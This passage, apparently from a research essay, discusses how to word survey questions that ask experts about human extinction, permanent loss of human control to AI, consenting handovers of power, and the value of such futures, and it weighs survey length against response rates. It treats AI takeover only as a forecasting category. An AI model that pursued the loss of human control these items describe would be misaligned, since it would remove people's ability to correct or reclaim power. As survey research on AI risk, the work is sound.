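The extinction item adds little to a survey's length, but Barnett's scenario shows that even this item isn't perfectly clear. Respondents may wonder whether humanity is extinct if everyone has moved their minds onto computers. One more sentence would settle it: "Count people who move their minds onto computers as human."

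The control item is the longest, at 62 words, because it has to include the definition. The definition excludes rule by a few people through obedient AI. It covers a government whose ministers sign whatever their AI advisers write, but only if people could no longer take the power back. Respondents still have to judge which decisions are the most important. If humans kept only the solar system, for instance, respondents might reasonably say that humans still make all the decisions that affect them.

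The consent item is only 17 words long but is probably the least clear. Most adults might vote for a party that promises to hand over power, without understanding that the change is permanent. Or they might adopt AI for one task after another without ever agreeing to the overall transfer of power. The word "knowingly" is meant to exclude both cases, but people will apply it differently. A survey that only needs to separate bad outcomes from good ones could drop this item and ask about value once, which would shorten the survey by 25 words. But it could then no longer distinguish benevolent AI rule from a successful handover, which account for 5.4 and 10.8 percentage points respectively in the example.

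The value items still have some of the vagueness that the control item removes. "Most" sets the threshold at half, so Bensinger's 10% loss doesn't count. "By your own standards" specifies whose judgment to use, but not what to compare the future with. The one-star future would be a near-total loss to someone who cares about every reachable galaxy, while someone who cares about the people alive today might call it a triumph. No wording can remove that disagreement without telling respondents what to value, but separate items keep it from affecting their answers about control.

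These items are also conditional, and people misread conditional questions. Some superforecasters seem to have done so when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by checking each participant's forecasts for consistency and inviting participants to correct them. That works in a small study but would be harder with thousands of respondents.

A survey that also covers rule by a few people needs a separate item, such as "How likely is it that, within 100 years, a few people will use AI they control to gain permanent power over everyone else?" This adds 23 words and needs its own follow-up about value, because how good the outcome would be depends on what those people want.

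The five items and the definition total 126 words, which take less than a minute to read but longer to think about. AI Impacts' whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and adding questions could mean fewer people finish it. The economics survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues took participants eight hours on average. Only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, even though participants were paid $100 an hour for up to ten hours. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15%. The surveys differ in many other ways, so length may explain only part of the gap.

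AI Impacts keeps its survey short partly by giving different questions to different people. That would work poorly here, because each person's answer about control has to be multiplied by their answer about value. Suppose one respondent gives AI control a 50% chance and thinks 90% of such futures would lose most of their value, while another answers 10% to both. Their probabilities of losing both control and most of the value are 45% and 1%, with a mean of 23%. A survey that asked one group about control and another about value would have only the two averages, 30% and 50%. Multiplying those gives 15%, which is about a third too low because the respondent who considers AI control more likely also expects it to be worse.
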